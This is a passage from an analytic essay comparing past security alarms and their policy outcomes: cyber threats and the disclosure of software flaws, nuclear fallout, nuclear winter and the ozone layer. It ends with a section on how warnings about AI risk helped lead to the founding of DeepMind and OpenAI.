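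Some critics overstated what the directive did. Kaplan writes that it would have put every computer in America, including personal ones, under the NSA's gaze, but officials were only to encourage, advise and sometimes assist private companies. The General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) at first called the directive a positive step. Then in October 1986 John Poindexter, the national security adviser, issued a policy on "sensitive, but unclassified" information that covered economic, financial, industrial and agricultural data, among much else. The deputy director of the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, said he could not think of any data worth paying for that the policy left out. Database companies feared that the NSA would restrict what they could sell, and bankers already distrusted the agency because it planned to stop certifying the encryption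 they used. The White House withdrew the policy in March 1987.

The hearings also produced evidence that foreign spies were only part of the problem. In the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), witnesses describe government employees who committed fraud because security was lax. Auditors had examined 25 computer systems in 17 civilian agencies and found every one vulnerable, often because of basic lapses such as unchanged passwords. Only two systems had adequate staff training. Corry would call this a risk more than a threat, and the remedy was better routine security.

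Congress passed the Computer Security Act in 1987, and Reagan signed it the following January. The act made the National Bureau of Standards, soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), responsible for protecting unclassified information on civilian government computers, and it required staff training. The NSA kept responsibility for classified systems and had an advisory role. That role was large because the NSA knew far more about computer security than NIST did. EPIC says that a 1989 agreement between the two agencies was an attempt to give the NSA back some of the power it had lost.

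Congress could reverse this much because a civilian agency already existed to take over the work, banks and software companies had their own reasons to complain, and no disaster had happened to make their complaints sound irresponsible. Because the directive was public, opponents also had something specific to attack, unlike the scientists who doubted the Soviet germ warfare programme.

### The electronic Pearl Harbor

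In 1991 the security writer Winn Schwartau told a congressional subcommittee that the country's badly protected computers were "an electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to happen". Officials used the comparison for the next two decades. It implied that the United States would be the victim of a hostile state, and that anyone who did nothing would share the blame.

The Pentagon soon got its own evidence from Eligible Receiver, a June 1997 exercise in which an NSA team played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba. The team used equipment and software that anyone could get. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reports that it got into military networks and seriously disrupted the systems that commanders used to control their forces. One of the team's leaders said it had done only about 30 per cent of what it could have. Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* explains that the attacks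 on power grids and emergency telephone lines in eight cities, by contrast, took place only on paper.

The following February, intruders broke into unclassified military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, and some officials suspected Iraq. The FBI traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been coaching them. The case resembled *WarGames* more than a surprise attack by a foreign military. A Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing concluded that the episode had confirmed the findings of Eligible Receiver. It did confirm that the computers were vulnerable, but it also showed how easily officials could blame the wrong country.

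In December 1998 the Pentagon set up a small task force to defend its networks. The task force later took on offensive operations too, and after several reorganisations its work passed to US Cyber Command, which Defense Secretary Robert Gates created in 2009. The NSA's director also headed the new command. Congress did not repeat the fight of the 1980s, partly because the command's main job was to protect military networks and because civilian agencies kept formal responsibility for the rest.

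Kaplan says that the command's budget rose from $2.7 billion to $7 billion in three years and that its "attack teams" grew from 900 people to 4,000. The budget figures must include other Pentagon spending, since Congress gave the command itself only about $447 million for 2014. The command did grow, but more of the growth was in defence than Kaplan implies, because 68 of the 133 teams it planned were for defending networks.

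In 2008, malicious software from an infected memory stick spread through classified military networks, and American officials blamed Russian intelligence. William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, later called this the worst breach the military had suffered and a turning point. That breach makes it hard to credit the Pearl Harbor warnings with creating Cyber Command. The Eligible Receiver exercise deserves more credit than any speech, because it led directly to the first task force. But so much of the military already ran on computers that some kind of cyber command would almost certainly have come without the warnings or the exercise.

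Leon Panetta, who succeeded Gates, gave the best-known version of the warning in October 2012. He spoke of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which attackers might derail trains carrying lethal chemicals, contaminate water supplies or black out large parts of the country. He was trying to persuade Congress to set security standards for the companies that run such systems. A bill to do this had stalled in the Senate in August, and it failed again a month after his speech. President Barack Obama then asked NIST to write voluntary standards. Cyber Command, which could expand without new powers over private business, kept growing throughout.

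Other countries were arming too, and Kaplan counts more than twenty with military cyber units by the middle of Obama's presidency. The threat was real, since rivals were breaking into American networks, but the United States also helped drive the race. By 2010 American and Israeli software, later known as Stuxnet, had wrecked perhaps a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran expanded its own cyber forces, and in 2012 hackers whom American officials linked to Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's national oil company. Panetta cited that attack in his speech as evidence of the danger but did not mention Stuxnet.

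Some NSA analysts had foreseen this around 1980. As they found more ways into Soviet communications, they realised that "anything we're doing to them, they can do to us", in Kaplan's words. Their reasoning was sensible, but it meant that each American success made the Soviet threat look bigger, whether or not the Soviets had done anything.

### Repair the flaw or keep it

An agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can tell the maker, who will repair it for everyone, including the agency's targets. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it, which leaves its own country's hospitals and banks exposed to anyone else who finds it. Missiles do not pose this problem, because a country can build them without making its own cities more vulnerable.

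The NSA both spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, and for much of its history spying had more prestige. Kaplan writes that in the early 1980s its managers were reluctant to fix security holes in commercial equipment because foreign targets used the same products. The people who tested American equipment worked in a separate building twenty minutes' drive away and had little contact with the eavesdroppers.

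Since about 2010 the US government has had a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. An agency submits a newly found flaw to a group of officials from several departments, who consider how many people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how useful the flaw is for intelligence and how likely others are to find it. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its review, but it did not say how long it had used them first.

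Researchers disagree about how often two parties find the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied about 200 secret flaws in 2017 and estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed fewer than 6 per cent of them in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied flaws already reported to software makers and put rediscovery at 15 to 20 per cent a year. The lower figure is the better guide to the NSA's stockpile because it is based on flaws that were also kept secret. But it does not account for theft, and it will go out of date if AI systems such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos let many more people find flaws.

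The NSA had a tool called EternalBlue that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the agency used it for more than five years. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April, and in May someone used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment.

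WannaCry, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Estimates of the worldwide damage run from $4 billion to $8 billion. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health service trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The government put the cost to the health service at £92 million. The damage would have been worse if Marcus Hutchins, a young British researcher, had not found a way to stop the attack within hours. The month after WannaCry, Russian military hackers used the same tool, among others, in an attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage from that attack at $10 billion.

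In the NSA's defense, WannaCry's victims had not installed a fix that Microsoft had published two months earlier, and Britain's National Audit Office found that the health service could have prevented the attack with basic precautions. But if the NSA had reported the flaw five years earlier, far fewer computers would still have had it by 2017, and thieves would have had nothing so useful to steal. The agency may have drawn the same conclusion. In January 2020 it reported another serious Windows flaw to Microsoft and, unusually, took public credit.

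### Did the warnings exaggerate?

In their 1998 book, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, who invented securitization theory, noted that the Pentagon described hackers as a catastrophic threat, but thought this had little effect outside the computer field. Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2009 that computer security had become a security field of its own, united by three kinds of argument. Officials imagine one failure setting off others until whole societies collapse, although nothing like this has ever happened. They also tie the danger to everyday life, treating a careless employee with a bad password as a weak point in national defence. And because few people understand the technology, experts can present political choices as technical ones.

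Myriam Dunn Cavelty, a Swiss political scientist, was more doubtful that securitization had succeeded. In a 2008 study of American policy, she found that officials talked about catastrophe but mostly responded with ordinary measures, such as sharing information with companies. The United States created Cyber Command a year later. This weakens her conclusion but doesn't overturn it, because civilian agencies still handle most of the work. In 2014 she argued that governments pursuing national security make ordinary people less secure by keeping software flaws open for their own use, a criticism that WannaCry later supported.

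Sean Lawson, an American communications scholar, compared the "cyber-doom" stories with real blackouts, natural disasters and the bombing of cities in wartime. He found that people rarely panic and usually cope, help each other and repair the damage. He and Michael Middleton later argued that waiting for a cyber Pearl Harbor had distracted Americans from other dangers, such as Russia's theft and publication of Democratic Party emails in 2016. That operation destroyed no equipment but may have done more political harm than a blackout would have.

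Thomas Rid, a political scientist, went further in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, published as an article and then as a book in 2013. He argued that an act of war must be potentially lethal, serve some further purpose and be political, and that no known cyberattack had met all three conditions. He classed what people called cyberwar as sabotage, spying or subversion. Tom Johansmeyer relies on Rid in RUSI's *AI and Cyber* (2025), where he says that governments securitized cyber threats too early and are now doing the same with AI. He cites the frequent use of words such as "could" and "may" in warnings about these threats as evidence of exaggeration. This is unfair, because any warning about something that has not happened yet needs such words.

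Attacks on infrastructure did happen. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In February 2022, as Russian troops invaded, an attack on a satellite company disabled modems across Europe and cut the remote connection to thousands of German wind turbines. Rid could fairly call both attacks sabotage, and neither was nearly as severe as the poisoned water and derailed trains Panetta had described, but they were the kind of attack people had been warning about.

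Johansmeyer also points to Russia's disappointing cyber results in Ukraine, which were partly due to better defences. After the earlier blackouts, Ukraine and its allies spent years strengthening its networks, and in April 2022 they stopped an attack that Ukrainian officials said would have cut power to about two million people. Rid was right about war, and Lawson has good evidence that societies cope. It is less clear that the warnings did more harm than good, because nobody knows how much of this defensive work governments would have paid for without them.

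### Voluntary rules

In July 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed at the United Nations on eleven norms for how countries should behave in cyberspace. For example, countries should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime, and should encourage people to report software flaws. On 23 December the General Assembly called on all countries to follow these norms. That same day, hackers whom American officials later identified as Russian military officers caused the first Ukrainian blackout.

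The norms are voluntary. A later group of experts failed to agree on a report in 2017, but all UN members endorsed the norms again in 2021. In July 2025 they agreed to set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, to take over the talks in 2026. It can discuss violations but cannot investigate or punish them. American officials say Chinese hackers have meanwhile hidden in the networks of American power and water companies so they could disrupt them in a war. China denies this.

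The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit was easier to agree on because neither superpower much wanted them. Many governments, by contrast, use hacking tools every day for spying, and the access that lets a spy read a power company's files may also let a saboteur shut it down. An inspector would have to see the tools to count them, and a tool soon stops working once other people have seen it.

A narrower agreement worked somewhat better for a while. In September 2015 Obama threatened sanctions over the theft of trade secrets, and President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal them to help its own companies. Security firms then saw far fewer Chinese break-ins at American businesses, although the decline had begun a year earlier. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

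## Three alarms that ended in restraint

Governments agreed to limit open-air nuclear tests, a class of missiles based mainly in Europe, and the chemicals that destroy ozone. Outsiders could detect or count all three, whereas they cannot count a country's hacking tools. Alarming warnings came before each agreement, and the people who gave them mostly described the technology as the danger, not a foreign enemy. But governments also had other reasons to agree, and the warnings explain far more about the ozone treaty than about the missile treaty.

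### Fallout

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini atoll. Its designers expected a yield of 8 megatons, but it reached 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive ash fell on 236 people living on nearby islands and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One crew member died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reproduces a secret military study from that May, which found that the bomb had made about 5,000 square miles hazardous to human life. A month after the test, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru of India called for a halt to nuclear testing.

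Linus Pauling warned about strontium-90, which the body absorbs as it does calcium. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. The following year, radioactive deposits turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Scientists and other residents of St Louis collected about 320,000 baby teeth to measure the strontium in them. CounterPunch's *The Legacy of the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2013) says they found a fifty-fold increase between 1950 and 1963, which sounds worse than it was because there had been hardly any fallout in 1950.

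The Atomic Energy Commission denied that nuclear tests were harming anyone's health, although its own studies raised doubts about this. Many years later, government researchers tentatively estimated that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. Because American campaigners could blame their own government, they did not need to present a foreign country as the threat.

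President Eisenhower was interested in a halt to testing from the start, mainly to protect his country's reputation. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his advisers in May 1954. But the commission and the Pentagon wanted to keep testing, and he was reluctant to overrule them. In 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe argued that a ban would also help the United States militarily, by preserving its lead in nearly every size of weapon. That autumn the Americans, the Soviets and the British stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban.

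The talks soon stalled over how to detect cheating. Experts from both sides had agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect small explosions in the air and 90 per cent of underground ones above five kilotons. Then American analysts announced that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. They were wrong because they had badly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Soviet scientists said so at the time, but the American work was so secret that the error took several years to find. Washington asked for 20 inspections a year and eventually considered five or six, while Khrushchev offered two or three. He later wrote that inspectors would have learned that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position".

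The Soviets resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the Americans followed two weeks later. Despite seven years of protest, the two countries tested more than 200 weapons between them by the end of 1962. The Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and anti-testing campaigner, carried messages between them and helped write the conciliatory speech that Kennedy gave in June 1963, according to OpEdNews (2023). In July, negotiators in Moscow agreed to ban all tests except those underground. The Partial Test Ban Treaty needed no inspectors because each country could detect explosions in the air with its own instruments.

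Burr and Montford show that the spread of nuclear weapons was one of Kennedy's central concerns. He feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and he worried most about China. He told his envoy to find out whether Khrushchev would consider joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. The Soviets did not want West Germany to get the bomb. Both governments would have had these reasons for a ban even if fallout had been harmless.

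But a ban that allows underground tests is a poor way to stop other countries from developing the bomb, as some of Kennedy's advisers pointed out. Concern about fallout better explains why the treaty banned some tests and not others. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had proposed much the same bargain in early 1959 so that underground testing could continue. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told him it was politically impossible. Four years later, the treaty gave the public cleaner air and let the weapons laboratories keep most of what McCone had wanted.

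There would probably have been no treaty in 1963 without the campaign against fallout. Eisenhower had started the talks largely because foreigners disliked American testing, and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave protest groups and Pauling more credit than he gave the government's own arms control experts. But the treaty also required the Cuban missile crisis and terms the military would accept. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the ban on condition that underground testing continued.

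The two superpowers then conducted more than a thousand underground tests. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Burr and Montford call the treaty a public health success but also a sign of deeper failure, because it made underground testing routine. The treaty also took away the campaigners' best argument. *From Activism to Apathy*, Boyer's study of American opinion after 1963, describes how the public lost interest in nuclear weapons once the fallout scare had passed. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but has never come into force.

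### Nuclear winter

Twenty years after the test ban, scientists found another way nuclear weapons could harm the country that used them. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks published an article on what smoke from burning cities and forests would do to the atmosphere. The astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues then studied the question, and *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan 1983) explained their results to readers of *Foreign Affairs*. Black smoke would rise and absorb sunlight, heating the air around it and leaving the ground below dark and cold. In their main scenario, a war with about 10,400 explosions, temperatures far from the coast dropped by 30 to 40°C and took months to recover. Crops would fail across the northern hemisphere.

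They also found that 1,000 fairly small warheads, with less than 1 per cent of the explosive power of the world's nuclear arsenals, could cause severe cooling if they hit city centres. Sagan suggested that the threshold for such cooling was, very roughly, a few hundred explosions over cities. The two superpowers had nearly 50,000 nuclear weapons, so he concluded that they had to give up almost their entire arsenals. The argument also weakened the case for striking first, since an attacker might starve its own people even if the other side never fired back.

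Sagan said his model was simplified, because it tracked how smoke moved up and down but not how it spread around the globe. His critics objected more to the publicity. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) reports that the organisers of the conference that launched the findings hired a public relations agency in April 1983, six months beforehand. Sagan also published an article about the findings in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, the day before the conference opened. Such publicity was unusual for a scientific paper, but nearly 100 scientists had already examined the findings at a closed meeting that April.

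Government scientists had also privately reached similar results. In August 1983 a team at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calculated that a large war could cut sunlight in the northern hemisphere by 90 per cent and cool some land by up to 30°C. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) reports that Edward Teller, a co-founder of the laboratory, looked for ways to refute nuclear winter but admitted that he could not rule it out. News clips collected by Retro Report show that by March 1985 a National Academy of Sciences panel and the Pentagon had both accepted that nuclear winter was possible.

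In 1986 new models that tracked smoke around the globe predicted much milder cooling, which some scientists called a nuclear autumn. The GAO, Congress's auditor, noted that year that the models still could not properly represent how smoke moved or how moisture affected it. Scientists still disagree. A 2022 study led by Lili Xia estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. Researchers at Los Alamos modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere than earlier studies had assumed. Cooling after a large war is plausible, but nobody knows how severe it would be. A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

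### The Day After

On 20 November 1983, three weeks after Sagan's conference, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about people in Kansas and Missouri who survive a nuclear war. About 100 million people watched. Overpeck (2012), in *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'*, notes that the Defense Department offered to help with the production only if the script blamed the Soviet Union for starting the war. That change would have turned a film about a danger to everyone into one about an enemy. The film-makers refused, and viewers never learn for certain who started the war.

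Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt by both superpowers to making and testing new weapons, organised viewing parties for *The Day After*, but the film brought neither the flood of recruits they expected nor the panic conservatives expected. *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reports a telephone survey of 510 people shortly before the broadcast and 418 straight afterwards. Support for a freeze did not change, and neither did views on how likely or how terrible a nuclear war would be. The share who declined to say whether Reagan or his likely opponent, Walter Mondale, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47 to 58 per cent. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped the president.

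*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) reports larger effects from a slower survey, in which the same people answered questions two weeks before the broadcast and again after it. Nuclear war was more on their minds afterward, and they were more likely to say they would act to oppose it. But they also felt less able to make a difference and had less wish to survive a war. Many of these changes appeared even in people who had not watched, which suggests that the weeks of publicity mattered as well as the film.

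The two surveys mostly asked about different things, and people can become more worried about a war without changing their minds about arms policy. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI, cites the second survey when it lists the film among those that have mobilised people, and adds that the film affected policy. The survey found a greater intention to act, but it did not measure policy. Powell finds that Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982, before most of them had heard of the film or nuclear winter, so the film did not start the fear.

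Reagan saw the film before it was broadcast. It upset him, but in private he treated it as a reason to carry on with existing policy. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October, Reagan (1983) wrote that it "left me greatly depressed" and that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent". Five weeks later he called it "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that "we're going to take it over" as an argument for that policy. His secretary of state, George Shultz, went on ABC straight after the broadcast to make the argument.

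### Star Wars

Reagan had already announced his own answer to the danger on 23 March 1983, when he proposed research into defences that could shoot down nuclear missiles. The programme was called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and nicknamed Star Wars. Fear of nuclear war was then close to its height. In June 1982 at least half a million people had marched against nuclear weapons in New York, and in some polls eight in ten Americans supported a freeze, though just as many doubted that the Soviets would respect one. The protests made Reagan want an alternative to the freeze, but he also had reasons of his own that predated them. Lettow (2006), in *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, argues that Reagan had thought about nuclear weapons since long before he ran for governor of California and sincerely wanted to get rid of them.

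SDI shows that leaders can accept that a weapon threatens all of humanity and still respond by starting a new military programme. In an interview published by the Reagan Library (1985), Reagan repeated the scientists' warning that a nuclear war might "wipe out the Earth as we know it" while explaining why the country needed missile defences. He compared them to the gas masks that soldiers kept after countries banned poison gas, and said he would continue the research even if the Soviets agreed to cut their weapons deeply. Sagan drew the opposite conclusion from the same science. The Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study* quotes him as saying you would have to be "really loony-tunes" to bet the human race on SDI.

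The Soviets saw SDI as a threat rather than a purely defensive measure, because a country that could stop most missiles might dare to strike first and use its defences against whatever the other side had left. They also worried that tests in space would lead to offensive weapons there, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media. This was a textbook security dilemma. The United States spent about $30 billion on SDI in ten years and never built the missile shield.

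### Who deserves credit for the INF Treaty?

In December 1987 Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all of both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each side let the other's inspectors watch its missiles being destroyed and take up posts outside one of its missile factories, although Khrushchev had treated proposals for such inspections as a cover for spying.

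The television producer David Craig gives the film some of the credit in his book, subtitled *How 'The Day After' Helped End the Cold War* and discussed in GBH's *Forty Years After "The Day After"* (2023). The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, has dismissed as a myth the story that Reagan sent him a telegram after the treaty saying that the film had played a part.

A more careful version of the argument is that Reagan changed in late 1983. The political scientist Beth Fischer pointed out in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that he began to speak more gently about the Soviet Union in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power. In the preceding months he had seen the film, sat through what he called a "most sobering" briefing on nuclear war plans, and begun to realise that Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of an American attack. The film may have contributed, but its effect can't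 be separated from the effects of the other two.

The film's influence on the INF Treaty is much harder to find. Reagan had proposed getting rid of these missiles in November 1981, two years before the film. Three days after the broadcast, the Soviets walked out of the talks when the United States began deploying its own missiles in Europe. They returned in 1985. At a summit in Iceland in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev nearly agreed on far larger cuts, but the deal collapsed because Reagan would not accept limits on testing SDI. Gorbachev made the INF Treaty possible in February 1987, when he stopped insisting that any agreement on missiles in Europe also restrict SDI.

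Gorbachev wanted to revive a failing economy, and for that he needed calmer relations with the West and lower military spending. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986 had also given him some idea of what a nuclear war might be like. Hawks argue that the American missiles in Europe forced him to negotiate, and he did accept almost exactly the terms Reagan had offered in 1981. But earlier Soviet leaders had faced the same missiles and rejected those terms.

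In Salon's *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia* (2000), Gorbachev recalls that the nuclear winter models made by Russian and American scientists were "a great stimulus to us". The idea could easily have reached him through Yevgeny Velikhov, his science adviser, who had earlier worked with Sagan. Spencer's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997* describes Velikhov as highly influential in moving Soviet policy towards disarmament. But Gorbachev made his remark long afterwards, when he was running an environmental organisation. American analysts wrote in December 1984 that the private views of the Soviet leaders of the time were "not known", according to a document at The Black Vault. They also judged, in the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, that Soviet research came almost entirely from American ideas, data and models.

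The treaty also made little sense as a response to nuclear winter, because it removed only a few per cent of the two arsenals and left tens of thousands of warheads, far above Sagan's threshold. The United States and the Soviet Union would probably have signed it without the film or the climate models, but probably not without Gorbachev.

The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia for years of building a missile that broke it. In November 2024 Russia fired a new missile of a type the treaty had banned at Ukraine, and in August 2025 it said it would no longer observe its voluntary limits on deploying such missiles.

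### The ozone layer

The warning mattered most in the case of the ozone treaty, which has lasted. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the cheap and apparently harmless gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops.

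Molina and Rowland warned that everyone was in danger from CFCs, which were used in spray cans that most people had in the bathroom. CFC manufacturers called the hypothesis unproven. The trade magazine *Aerosol Age* speculated that Rowland was working for the KGB, but few people took up the idea. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans that used CFCs, and the United States banned most of these cans in 1978, but CFC production for other uses kept growing.

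In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that more than a third of the ozone over their station had been disappearing every spring. Nobody had predicted anything so severe. In September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Within a few years they strengthened it to an almost complete ban.

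Historians disagree about how much the ozone hole contributed. Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused it, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, said the delegates deliberately left it out of the talks. But television was covering the hole at the time, and the delegates probably had it in mind.

Business interests mattered as well. DuPont, the largest producer, made only about 2 per cent of its revenue from CFCs. It had studied substitutes in the 1970s but shelved them because they cost more and nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal. In 1986, a year before Montreal, American producers came out in favour of international limits because they expected tighter rules at home and wanted a treaty that would bind their European competitors too. A ban was affordable because substitutes were possible, and the prospect of one gave companies a reason to develop them.

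The American government also calculated that the treaty was worth it for the United States alone, because the benefit of preventing skin cancers would far outweigh the cost. Not everyone in the administration was convinced, and Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, reportedly suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead.

The protocol discouraged countries from staying out by restricting trade with them. Members could not buy CFCs from outsiders, and later could not sell to them either, so a country that stayed out lost most of its market and its suppliers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from a fund to help them do so. China and India joined soon after the fund was set up. Every country is now a member.

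Governments report what they produce and trade, and scientists can check those reports by measuring the air. In 2018 American researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. Investigators traced much of the increase to factories in eastern China that made insulating foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019, though the cheating had gone unnoticed for several years.

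The World Meteorological Organization repeated in September 2025 that ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2066 over Antarctica. Without the warning of 1974, companies would have had no reason to give up a cheap and useful product, and scientists would have had to work out the cause of the Antarctic hole after it appeared. NASA researchers calculated that if CFC production had kept growing, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

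The comparison with weapons is seriously limited because ozone-depleting chemicals offered no military advantage. Armies did use some of them, for example to put out fires in tanks and aircraft, and the United States kept a reserve for this purpose. But a country that secretly made more CFCs than its rivals might have gained some sales without becoming any safer or stronger.

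## Warnings about AI from 2014 to 2025

AI offered companies far larger profits than CFCs had, and it offered governments a possible military advantage. From 2014 a growing number of people warned that it might also escape human control and kill everyone. Some of those who took this most seriously set up companies to build AI, and by 2025 the American government was calling AI a race it had to win. The warnings helped start the companies, but the race between states mostly had other causes.

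### The companies

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that a machine much cleverer than people would be very hard to control and might destroy them while pursuing whatever goal they had given it. Elon Musk read it and wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Both men thought the technology and whoever built it carelessly put everyone in danger, and neither worried mainly about a foreign enemy.

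Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, had been giving similar warnings for more than a decade. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at almost any mental work.) Altman credited him with helping DeepMind get funding and with being "critical in the decision to start openai" (full text in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman was partly needling a critic who had blamed him and his competitors for endangering humanity, but there is other evidence of Yudkowsky's influence on both companies.

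Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. According to TIME, they wanted to develop AGI and use it to solve humanity's problems. Their goal was more a scientific ambition than a response to a threat, although Legg was already worried about the dangers and later led the company's work on AGI safety. 1843's *DeepMind and Google* describes how Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to the Singularity Summit, a conference Yudkowsky had helped to found, because he wanted one minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded it. Thiel invested, but not because the warnings had frightened him. He had told the same conference in 2009 that he was less afraid of a robot uprising than of the technology taking too long to arrive.

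Yudkowsky's writing had alarmed Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, who invested later and ended up with about 1 per cent of DeepMind. According to *Book review*, a discussion of a 2026 biography of Hassabis, Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. The founders ran short of money and sold DeepMind to Google in 2014. Without people like Yudkowsky, DeepMind might have started later or smaller, but Google already had a research group in the same field and was buying other AI companies.

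The evidence is much stronger for OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had decided the answer was "almost definitely not". He therefore thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection released by OpenAI and through Musk's lawsuit against it. Altman was writing privately, seven months before OpenAI existed, so the email is better evidence of his motives than anything the founders later said in court.

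Musk told the court in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, once called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) also reports that OpenAI's lawyer responded by attributing the lawsuit to "sour grapes". But Musk did fear Google at the time. In February 2016 he wrote to colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He guessed that its chance of success would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, and added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". American air force analysts had reasoned similarly about Soviet missiles. DeepMind was a formidable competitor, but three years later it was still far from AGI.

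Altman and Musk wanted to protect humanity, but they acted on the danger posed by a rival company. A warning about the technology became a reason to race, even though no government was involved.

The founders had other motives too. Altman testified in May 2026 that they did not think AGI could be under any one person's control (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). In June 2015, though, he had proposed that five people, including himself and Musk, should decide how to use it whenever it was unclear what was good for the world. The founders shared their early research partly to help them recruit. When someone whose name is blacked out in the emails warned that openness might make AI more dangerous, the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, replied that the founders could share less as they got closer to building it.

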